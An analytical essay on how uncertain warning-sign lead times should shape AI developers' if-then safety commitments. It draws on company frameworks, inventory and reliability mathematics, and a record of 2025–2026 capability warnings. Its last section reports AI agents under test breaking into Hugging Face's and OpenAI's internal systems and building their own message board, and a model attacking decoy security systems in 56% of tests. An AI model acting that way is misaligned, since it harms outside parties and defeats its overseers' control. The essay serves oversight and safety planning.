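# How uncertain lead times of warning signs should shape if-then safety commitments

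## What is an if-then safety commitment, and what is the lead time of a warning sign?

An if-then safety commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, that a specified finding about an AI model will trigger specified safeguards or a halt. A developer (or a regulator) names a dangerous ability and the protections that a model with that ability would need, and commits not to proceed until those protections work. Most leading AI companies have published safety policies that contain such commitments.

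Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of an if-then commitment in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He had worked on the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will, if necessary, delay deployment or further development until they are. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire capability.

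The "if" limits the burden of the commitment, because developers can carry on as before with models that lack the tripwire capability. Karnofsky wanted a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. He also thought the conditional form could win over people who disagree about how near the danger is. Those who expect dangerous models soon can sign because the safeguards would follow soon, and those who expect them in the distant future, or never, can sign because the commitment requires little more than some testing for now.

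One of Karnofsky's criteria for choosing tripwires, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), is that the safeguards could be hard to build. If a quick, cheap measure would remove a risk, the developer may as well take it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. His examples of hard safeguards include a model that users cannot trick into giving dangerous help, and storage secure enough to prevent theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and strip of its restrictions). Both take long preparation and perhaps new inventions. If-then commitments are therefore meant for risks whose safeguards are slow to build, and an early warning matters most for those same risks.

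### How the commitments entered company policies

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025 and describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

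The frameworks differ considerably in detail but share a basic structure, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lays out. The developer works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and uses that to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It tests its models against the threshold, typically during training, before release and afterwards. A model that reaches the threshold needs better security for its weights and tighter limits on what users can make it do. If the developer cannot provide these, it halts deployment or development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

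If-then commitments differ in what the developer must stop doing, which affects when safeguards are due. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A model at the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, so the deadline is earlier by the full time between having a model and releasing it.

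Lawmakers have since built on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own framework, including the thresholds they use. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also build on these documents.

### One commitment on a timeline

Help with biological weapons is the standard example. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the published thresholds in this area all describe, with slight variations, a model that significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts,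 or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer gives an unusually concrete version of an if-then commitment. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and must keep its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

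In a made-up example, a developer finishes a model on 1 March that is good enough at laboratory troubleshooting to set off an alert, if anyone runs the right test. Somebody runs it on 1 May, and the company starts work on filters for dangerous conversations and on security for its weights. On 1 September, it finishes training a successor that can talk a novice through the whole job. The filters and security are both working by 1 February of the next year. If nothing prevented it, somebody would use the successor to cause a disaster a month later, on 1 March.

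A warning sign is an observable result, such as a test score or an incident, that people take to predict a later harm. Here it is the result that the March model would have given. Four terms describe the timing:

| Term | Starts | Ends | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | when anyone could first have seen the sign (1 March) | with the harm it predicts (1 March, a year later) | 12 months |
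| Detection delay | when anyone could first have seen the sign (1 March) | when somebody notices it (1 May) | 2 months |
| Response time | when somebody notices the sign (1 May) | when working safeguards exist (1 February) | 9 months |
| Slack | when working safeguards exist (1 February) | with the harm (1 March) | 1 month |

So

slack = lead time − detection delay − response time = 12 − 2 − 9 = 1 month.

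If the harm had come on 1 December instead, the lead time would have been nine months and the slack minus two months. Negative slack means the safeguards are late. Lead time can also be zero, if the harm is the first visible sign, or negative, if the sign becomes visible only after the harm.

Detection delay depends on the kind and quality of the tests as well as how often a developer runs them. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is much less informative. In more convincing tests, volunteers carry out harmless laboratory tasks that are as hard as the dangerous ones, but Karnofsky warns that these take significant time. He proposes keeping "limit evals" in reserve, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a company needs a test of that kind to be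 convinced, the months spent running it are part of the delay. Testers may also miss an ability that a better test would have found sooner, because they prompted the model poorly or gave it too few tools.

Response time is just as easy to underestimate, because it includes deciding what to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to wait until a model has reached the relevant level before choosing specific mitigations, based on the threats at that time. Waiting is reasonable because nobody can foresee every safeguard that a future model will need, but it means the response time has to cover choosing the safeguards as well as building them.

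Where the lead time ends can also depend on the safeguard. Karnofsky's attacker works for six months with the model's help. A filter added in the third month can still cut him off if he is using the company's own service, but nothing the company later adds to that service will affect him if he has stolen the weights. For security measures, it therefore makes sense to treat the theft as the harm and end the lead time there. The same warning sign can then leave positive slack for the filter but negative slack for the security work.

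### Two intervals inside the lead time

The twelve months in the example consist of two quite different stretches. Developers often set an alert threshold, a lower level that a model should reach before it reaches the capability threshold. The March model was at the alert threshold and the September model at the capability threshold, six months apart. Another six months went by between the dangerous capability and the harm. In general,

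lead time = (alert threshold to capability threshold) + (capability threshold to harm).

These depend on different things, and different people know about them, but they are easy to confuse when asking how much warning there will be.

The stretch that frameworks deal with runs from the alert threshold to the capability threshold. This is the safety buffer, which a developer can express in test score, computing power or time. Google defines its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, and explains that this allows for a model that reaches the critical level before the next round of assessment. Anthropic's original policy set the buffer as a multiple of computing power, with the justification that training could safely continue while the tests ran. Both companies therefore explain the buffer as covering the gap between tests, and neither ties its size to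 the months it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic planned instead to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

In the example, detection and response together take eleven months, but the model reaches the capability threshold in six. A developer that keeps its promise therefore has to hold the model back for five months until the safeguards are ready. If it breaks its promise, it still avoids the harm, which would have occurred a month after the safeguards were in place. But if the developer has set its capability threshold too high, a weaker model may cause harm before the threshold is reached, and safeguards that meet the developer's deadline will then be too late to prevent it.

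The time from capability to harm depends largely on conditions outside the company. Someone has to want to cause the harm, get access to the model and obtain the materials. Karnofsky points out that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for a person with expert advice. He also notes that passing tests in a controlled environment is different from raising real-world risk. He leaves aside some harms because society could contain them once they began, which assumes that defences would build up faster than the harm. If AI made fraud easier, for example, early losses might lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage grew too large.

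Companies seldom make such judgements explicit. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. Google comes close once, when it cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulative models as a reason against very costly security. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a method for using past cases and expert judgement to convert test results into an estimate of the risk of a biological attack. The method estimates risk, not time, but both estimates draw on much of the same knowledge about attackers.

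For the public, the boundary between the two stretches has no importance of its own. People are safe if the sum is long enough.

### The assumption about time

The commitment "Risk mitigations Y must be in place" doesn't specify a date. But a developer can keep it without halting only if the detection delay and response time together fit within the time between reaching the alert threshold and reaching the capability threshold. If they don't fit and the developer continues anyway, the public depends on whatever time is left before somebody causes harm. Anyone who adopts the commitment is therefore assuming something about these durations, even if nobody has written it down.

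The assumption becomes explicit when a company starts to plan. Karnofsky's primer describes a roadmap in which a company expects models with the tripwire capability in N years, so it must staff its teams to have the protections ready by then. The whole plan depends on N. In his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalled that one of the original goals was a "forcing function". He hoped that a company that had declared a model unsafe without certain protections would try very hard to get them in place. This can work even if the promise is less than ironclad, but the company needs enough time for its efforts to produce results.

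The original formula didn't need dates because it included a halt. If the safeguards are late, the developer waits, which delays harm from its own model but not from a rival's model with the same ability. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 for this reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Having safeguards ready when the danger arrives matters more when the promise to wait is weaker.

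No developer knows the lead time when it writes its framework. The same kind of test might give a year's notice of one ability and a week's notice of another, and there is some probability, called the late rate, that the slack will be negative. The developer still has to decide in advance where to set the thresholds, how large to make the safety buffers and what to include in the response plan.

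## Why does the spread of lead times matter, and not only the average?

In the example of the March and September models, the developer had a month to spare, but it could only have known that afterwards. Suppose it knows beforehand only that such signs usually come six months before the harm, and that the safeguards take four months. It can safely wait for a sign that nearly always comes five to seven months ahead, but not for one that comes anywhere from two months to two years ahead, because the safeguards might not be ready in time.

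### The late rate

Let L be the lead time and R the total response time, meaning the detection delay plus the response time. L is random, and for the moment the developer knows R. The safeguards are late whenever L is shorter than R, so

late rate = P(L < R).

Other fields make the same comparison. Fire-safety designers compare the time people need to escape with the time before conditions become unsurvivable (Purser, 2003, *ASET And RSET*). At the Kennedy Space Center, assessors assigned probability distributions to launch-pad hazards, then plotted the chance that astronauts and ground workers would survive against the time needed to reach safety (Joyner, *Probabilistic Survivability Versus Time Modeling*). Subtracting that chance from one gives the late rate for each value of R.

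For a worked example, let L follow a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a convenient assumption for a quantity that is always positive and occasionally very large. Two numbers describe the distribution: the median m, and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm, which measures the spread. Then

late rate = Φ( ln(R/m) / σ ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take a median of 6 months. If σ is 0.2, about two-thirds of lead times fall between 4.9 and 7.3 months. If σ is 0.8, the same share falls between 2.7 and 13.4 months.

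| Total response time R | Late rate with σ = 0.2 | Late rate with σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 3 months | under 0.1% | 19% |
| 4 months | 2% | 31% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 8 months | 92% | 64% |

With a response time of 4 months, the safeguards are late about one time in fifty under the narrow spread and nearly one time in three under the wide one. Someone who looked only at the average would prefer the wide spread, because a few very long lead times raise its mean to 8.3 months, compared with 6.1 for the narrow one. If the wide spread also had a mean of 6.1 months, the safeguards would be late 45% of the time.

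The formula also gives the warning a developer needs. To hold the late rate at 5%, the median lead time must be at least

m = R × e^(1.645σ),

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the lowest 5% of a bell curve. For R = 4 months, that is about 5.6 months under the narrow spread and 14.9 months under the wide one. The developer could instead keep the six-month sign and respond faster, but under the wide spread it would have to finish everything, detection included, in 1.6 months.

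A wider spread of lead times can reduce how often a slow developer responds late. In the last row of the table, the response takes 8 months, longer than the median lead time, and the wide spread has the lower late rate. A developer that slow responds in time only when the lead time is unusually long, which happens more often when lead times vary a lot. Even with the wide spread, it is late 64% of the time, so it should respond faster or look for an earlier sign.

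The lognormal distribution leaves out the worst possibility, a lead time of zero or less. If one harm in ten comes with no usable warning, the response will be late for at least 10% of harms, however fast it is and however long the lead time is in the other nine cases. The harms without a usable warning need a safeguard that is in place whether or not anyone has seen a sign.

### When the safeguards should be finished

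The 5% target is a choice, and it should depend on the downsides of finishing safeguards too early or too late. Early safeguards take engineers away from other work, and a filter may refuse harmless requests from biologists for months before any model is dangerous. Let t be the date the safeguards are finished, in months after the sign first became visible, and F(t) the probability that the harm has occurred by then.

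Suppose first that both costs grow in proportion to time. Each month between the finish and the harm costs c_e, and each month of harm before the finish costs c_l. Fraud is roughly like this, since every unprotected month adds losses. Now consider postponing the finish by one day. If the harm hasn't come yet, the developer saves a day of earliness cost. If it has, the developer pays for another day of lateness. Postponing is worthwhile until the two balance, when c_e × (1 − F(t)) = c_l × F(t), or

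F(t) = c_e / (c_e + c_l).

The developer should therefore finish when the probability that the harm has already happened equals c_e/(c_e + c_l). If being a month late is 19 times as bad as being a month early, that probability is 5%. With a median lead time of 6 months, the best date is 4.3 months after the sign under the narrow spread and 1.6 months under the wide one. If the two were equally bad, the best date would be the median, whatever the spread.

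Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 7*, trace it to a 1946 US Navy report about a newsboy who buys papers at 2 cents, sells them at 3, and must decide how many to stock. *The Critical Ratio Rule*, an appendix to their scheduling textbook, applies the same trade-off to time, with costs for finishing a job before or after its due date. Yano (1987), in *Setting Planned Leadtimes in Serial Production Systems with Tardiness Costs*, extended the problem to work done in successive stages, each of uncertain length. Safeguards are often built in such stages. For example, a team has to collect examples of dangerous conversations before it can train a filter on them.

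A wider spread of lead times increases the average loss even when a developer chooses the best date. If being late is 19 times as bad as being early, the average loss under the best plan is equivalent to being 2.1 months early with the narrow spread and 7.1 months early with the wide one. Part of the difference comes from the wide distribution's longer mean, but with equal means the wide spread's loss is still equivalent to 5.2 months. *The Effect of Lead Time and Demand Uncertainties* (Song et al., 2010) found the same pattern in inventory models, where less variable delivery times always lower the cost of the best policy, while shorter ones may not. A developer that is free to choose its date therefore generally does better with less spread, although extra spread can make a developer with a fixed, slow response time late less often.

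Many of the harms that if-then commitments address don't grow by the month. Once somebody has stolen a model's weights or released a pathogen, safeguards that come a week late may be no better than safeguards that come a year late. Let K be this single loss, and keep the earliness cost as before. The rule now depends on the hazard rate, which NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a US government statistics handbook, defines as the rate at which items that have survived so far are failing at a given instant. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading. In symbols,

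h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

where f(t) is the probability density of the harm at time t. For example, if 200 components are still working at the start of a month and 4 fail during it, the hazard rate is about 2% per month.

Postponing the finish by a short interval saves c_e times that interval, provided the harm hasn't come. It costs K if the harm comes within the interval, which has probability h(t) times the interval. The two balance when

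h(t) = c_e / K.

If the loss is as bad as finishing 100 months early, the developer should finish when the hazard rate reaches 1% per month. That happens 3.4 months after the sign under the narrow spread and 16 days after it under the wide one. The work normally takes four months and can't be done in 16 days, so under the wide spread the developer would have to start before the sign appears.

The rule applies only while the hazard rate is rising. With σ = 0.8, the rate peaks at about 17% per month around the sixth month and then slowly declines. If K were smaller than about six months of earliness cost, the rate would never reach c_e/K, and accepting the loss would cost less than building the safeguards. For catastrophic harms, K is far too large for this to happen.

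Where a harm involves both a single loss and continuing damage, the balance becomes

K × f(t) + c_l × F(t) = c_e × (1 − F(t)).

Setting K to zero gives the rule for proportional costs, and setting c_l to zero gives the hazard-rate rule. Baker and Trietsch credit a general condition of this kind to a 1951 paper on inventory by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, already proposes using a hazard rate for AI, by capping the existential risk that each frontier company may incur per month. The cap might be 1%, with outside assessors judging the risk, according to Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Under the hazard-rate rule, 1% would be the right trigger if a catastrophe were as bad as having the safeguards in place 100 months (a little over eight years) too early. Anybody who thinks human extinction is worse than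 that should want a lower figure. Monthly risk also accumulates, so a company that stayed at the 1% cap for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

### When the response time varies too

Developers don't know R in advance either. Baker and Trietsch report a field study in which the lognormal distribution fitted the durations of project activities, so it is a reasonable first guess for the time needed to build safeguards. If L and R both vary in this way (strictly, if their logarithms are jointly normal), the late rate is

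Φ( ln(m_R/m_L) / √(σ_L² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Lσ_R) ),

where m_L and m_R are the medians, σ_L and σ_R the spreads, and ρ the correlation between the logarithms. Reliability engineers have a name for the opposite probability, that a component's strength exceeds the load on it: stress-strength reliability. For independent quantities of any distribution, the integral in *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026) amounts to working out the late rate for each possible response time and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each response time is.

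If the median response time stays at 4 months but has a spread of 0.5, two-thirds of responses take between 2.4 and 6.6 months. Assuming lead time L and response time R are independent, the late rate then rises from 2% to 23% under the narrow spread of lead times, but only from 31% to 33% under the wide spread. Developers therefore gain most from making their response times predictable when their warning sign is very regular. If the sign is erratic, they gain little from this until they find a better sign or a much faster response.

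L and R may well depend on each other. The table uses the wide spread of lead times:

| Correlation ρ | Late rate with a median lead time of 6 months | Median lead time needed for a 5% late rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 37% | 29.0 months |
| 0 | 33% | 18.9 months |
| +0.7 | 24% | 10.3 months |

A negative correlation between lead time and response time means that the shortest warnings tend to coincide with the slowest responses. This could happen if an unfamiliar ability emerged suddenly. The lead time would be short because progress was fast, and the response would be slow because nobody had designed a safeguard. A burst of alerts would have a similar effect if the same few security engineers had to handle them all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory whose own AI systems speed up its capability research. If those systems sped up work on safeguards as much, short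 lead times would come with short response times, and the correlation would be positive.

The correlation moderately affects the late rate at a median of 6 months, but it has a very large effect on the warning needed for a 5% target. A developer that assumes independence may be planning for 19 months when it needs 29. Stock planners have made this kind of mistake, because the standard calculations assume that delivery times and demand are uncorrelated. *Sizing Inventory When Lead Time and Demand are Correlated* (Wang, Zinn and Croxton, 2010) explores situations where that assumption is false.

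When the two medians are equal, correlation has no effect, because the formula gives 50% whatever the spreads. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) proves a similar result for a different family of distributions, often used to model material fatigue.

### The same calculation in a warehouse

Businesses have long faced a similar problem with inventory. A warehouse reorders when its stock falls to a certain level, the reorder point, and must then serve customers from what is left until the delivery arrives. Inventory textbooks call this wait the "lead time", but it corresponds to the response time here. Demand during this wait corresponds to the growth of AI capabilities while a developer builds safeguards, the reorder point to the alert threshold, and the extra stock to the safety buffer.

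The usual formula, as Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada (2003), in *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks*, give it, is

safety stock = z × √( D × σ_d² + s² × d² ).

Here d is the average daily demand and σ_d its standard deviation, D is the average delivery time and s its standard deviation, and z depends on how often running out is acceptable (1.645 for 5% of order cycles). The first term under the root comes from variable demand and the second from variable delivery times. In one of their examples, demand averages 20 units a day with a standard deviation of 15, and deliveries take 10 days on average with a standard deviation of 5. The terms are 2,250 and 10,000, and the safety stock is 182 units. If every delivery took exactly 10 days, 78 units would be enough.

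Bagchi, Hayya and Chu, in *The effect of lead-time variability*, used a US Air Force case to warn planners against leaving out the second term. Even with that term, the formula is an approximation, because it treats total demand during the wait as a bell curve. Eppen and Martin (1988), in *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand*, showed by example that the formula's results can be far from the intended ones. Chopra and colleagues calculate that the warehouse in the case above actually needs 218 units if delivery times follow a gamma distribution, which is skewed.

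Chopra and colleagues also found an exception in warehouses to the rule that variance is bad. If a warehouse accepts running out in 40% of cycles, cutting the standard deviation of delivery times from 5 days to 4 raises the stock it needs from 20 units to 22. When skewed delivery times become more variable around the same average, the typical delivery comes slightly sooner and a few come much later. A warehouse that accepts frequent shortages benefits from the sooner deliveries and doesn't need enough stock to cover the latest ones. If it accepts running out in only 5% of cycles, the same cut in variability lowers the stock it needs from 218 units to 181.

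Many firms do operate with such modest targets, according to Chopra and colleagues, because they aim to meet 97 to 99% of demand from stock, which they can do while running out fairly often. In one of their examples, a firm that runs out in 39% of its order cycles still meets 98% of demand because each shortage is small. This kind of target depends on the size of the shortages, much as a loss proportional to lateness depends on the length of the delay. When being late at all causes a single large loss, only the number of late cases matters, so a developer guarding against catastrophe can't borrow the targets that firms use for ordinary stock.

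### When nobody knows the distribution

All these calculations assume that the developer knows the distribution of lead times. For dangerous AI abilities, it would have to estimate this distribution from a handful of events. According to NIST, the precision of such estimates depends on the number of failures observed and improves only with the square root of that number. A test in which 5 of 10 items fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Running more tests on harmless models therefore gives a developer little information about how long after a warning sign harm occurs.

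Suppose a developer has five past lead times: 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 months. If the next one comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the chance that it will be shorter than all five is one in six. A developer that plans on the shortest lead time it has seen therefore accepts about a 17% chance of being late. It would need 19 past cases to bring this down to 5%. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) finds that tens of observations are enough to perform very well in the newsvendor problem, but that more data can sometimes worsen the results of a planner who treats past observations as if they were the whole distribution. Even tens of observations would be a lot to have for a catastrophic harm, and AI may change so quickly that old cases no longer apply.

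If a warning sign appeared eight months ago and no harm has followed, we know only that the lead time exceeds eight months. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A developer that drops these cases will underestimate typical lead times, because the long ones are the most likely to be unfinished. When a safeguard succeeds, nobody can observe when the harm would have come without it. Similarly, a shop that sells out doesn't learn how many more customers would have bought. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) finds that a planner's unavoidable worst-case regret grows with the width of the range in which the planner has no observations.

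The most familiar way for a developer in this position to plan is to estimate a low quantile, a lead time that only a small share of cases fall below. A lognormal distribution fitted to the five cases has a 5% quantile of 2.5 months. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the fitted median and spread. The standard correction for having only five cases is simple but often forgotten, and it lowers the estimate to 1.7 months. It doesn't help if short lead times don't follow the lognormal shape, and five cases give almost no evidence about whether they do.

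Planning for the worst case requires no probabilities, only the shortest possible lead time. If that is one month, the developer must finish its safeguards within a month. If it is zero, the safeguards must be permanent. *Single-item lot sizing problem under budgeted lead-time uncertainty* (Guillaume, Kasperski and colleagues, 2026) softens this approach for factories whose deliveries may take longer than planned. It sets a budget for the total uncertainty and varies it to produce plans ranging from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. In a simple version, a developer might build three safeguards in succession, each of which normally takes two months and at worst four. The optimistic plan allows six months and the pessimistic one twelve, while a budget of two extra months across all three safeguards gives eight.

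Least regret is a compromise. Regret is the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost, had the developer known the truth. The developer chooses the date for which the largest possible regret is smallest. If the lead time lies somewhere between a and b months and costs are proportional, that date is

t = (c_e × b + c_l × a) / (c_e + c_l).

With lateness again 19 times as costly as earliness, the methods give these finishing dates:

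| Method | Lead time between 1 and 20 months | Between 0 and 20 months | Between 1 and 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quantile (5%, corrected) | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Worst case | 1 month | 0 months | 1 month |
| Least regret | about 2 months | 1 month | about 3 months |

The last column shows an awkward property of least regret. If the developer learns that the harm might take 40 months to arrive, it finishes a month later, even though an early harm is no less likely than before. Baker and Trietsch argue that the method isn't truly robust. They prefer to express the planner's beliefs as a probability distribution, even without data, because people have to make decisions anyway and those decisions imply such beliefs. This opens the beliefs to criticism, but the quality of the plan still depends on how accurate they are.

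When the harm is a single catastrophic loss, any date later than the shortest possible lead time carries a possible regret of K. Finishing by that time carries a regret of at most the loss from being early until month b. If K is larger, the least-regret and worst-case methods recommend the same date. Before arguing about methods, a developer should therefore settle whether the harm grows with each month of delay or happens once.

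Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies least regret to a related AI problem. A regulator must fix how a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and chooses the fixed division with the smallest worst-case regret, measured in added probability of catastrophe. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, not knowing how well it works adds at most 0.28 percentage points. Where it does, the increase reaches 5.9 points in one of his main scenarios. But a plan with little regret can still be dangerous. In a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the best fixed division that leaves capability research untouched lowers that chance only to 58%, even when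 the regulator knows how well safety research works.

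## How much warning have AI danger signs given so far, and why has it varied?

Since early 2025, AI companies have published enough warnings about their own models to allow a first measurement of lead times. The time from a warning to the threshold it pointed to has ranged from 25 days to about eight months, with a median of about 12 weeks. Two of Google DeepMind's warnings had still not been followed by a critical level after nine months. In July 2026, harm occurred before OpenAI had flagged any model as possibly reaching its top threshold for cyberattacks.

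### Biology in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it ran all its models under a baseline set of protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It reserved the stricter ASL-3 protections for models that had reached certain capability thresholds or that it could not show were well short of them. Claude 3.7 had improved in every risk area the company tested, and volunteers who used it did somewhat better at harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 but wrote in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3.

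Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, 87 days after the warning, when it launched Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It had not yet worked out whether Opus 4 needed the new protections, but activated them anyway so that it could develop and test them before they became necessary. The protections included more than 100 security controls, as well as filters that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic had already made significant progress on them when it gave the warning in February, so building them took longer than 87 days.

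OpenAI gave less notice. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. Its best reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below that threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company gave no exact date, but its head of safety systems expected some of o3's successors to reach it.

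The first such model, ChatGPT agent, came out 29 days later. It belongs to the same family as o3 and can also operate a web browser and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated it as High, though it acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, so the 29-day gap reflects how far ahead OpenAI chose to announce its decision much more than how fast the ability grew. OpenAI could be ready in a month because it had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used them to fix problems in its review process.

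Google DeepMind's warning came from its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), the company judged that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach that threshold. It could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards as a precaution and kept studying the question.

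In November, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that Deep Think, the subject of the August alert, had not reached the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of biology questions. Between August and November, Google DeepMind had revised its framework. The old critical level described a model that could significantly assist a poorly resourced person with scientific protocols. The new one also considers how much additional real-world harm would be likely to result. The August alert may have been a false alarm, or the company may have raised the threshold beyond what the later model could reach. Finding out would require testing both models against both definitions.

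### Cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's cyber alert has lasted longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger it, some time before August 2025, followed by Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. The company found in the model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. It reached the same conclusion about *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) in May. The alert has therefore been active for at least nine months without the company finding that a model had reached the critical level.

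OpenAI's path was faster. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, on 19 November 2025, it expected its models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It released GPT-5.3-Codex 78 days later, on 5 February 2026, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI again acted as a precaution without definitive evidence, in this case evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

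The next threshold, Critical, is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It confirmed that Astra was Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

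That took 25 days. OpenAI already had Astra when it gave the August notice, so the notice was not a forecast about a later model. Experts needed the time to confirm what Astra could do, for example by having it break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. Most of the 25 days were therefore detection delay. The public had more protection than this suggests, because OpenAI had not released the model and held back parts of its development while it strengthened the safeguards. The 208 days between the first model at High and the first at Critical may be the better measure of advance notice.

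The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the one interval that no AI company judged for itself. It builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending that network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, but the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Between seven and eight months passed between a model first beating the easier network and models beating the hardest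 one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could develop cyberattacks. Agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, and researchers later discovered that agents had built their own message board. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

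At that point OpenAI had rated earlier models, including the then-recent GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but had not flagged any model as possibly Critical. It did so between one and five weeks later, for Astra, which had played no part in the incident. The lead time was therefore negative if measured from the Critical notice, but five to six months if measured from the first High rating in February.

OpenAI already had working safeguards at the time of the break-in, so the longer figure doesn't mean that it needed more time to build them. After testing this later, OpenAI believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they were not in place where the agents were running. The incident happened during development, when OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only at Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating. A developer that calculates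 its slack from the day it finishes a safeguard can get a comfortably positive number and still suffer the harm if the safeguard is only on its products.

A cyber threshold based on ability alone can also miss part of the danger. How likely a model is to cause this kind of harm depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do, and the two don't have to rise together. After the incident, OpenAI added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did, although a ranking by ability would have treated it as the more likely to attack.

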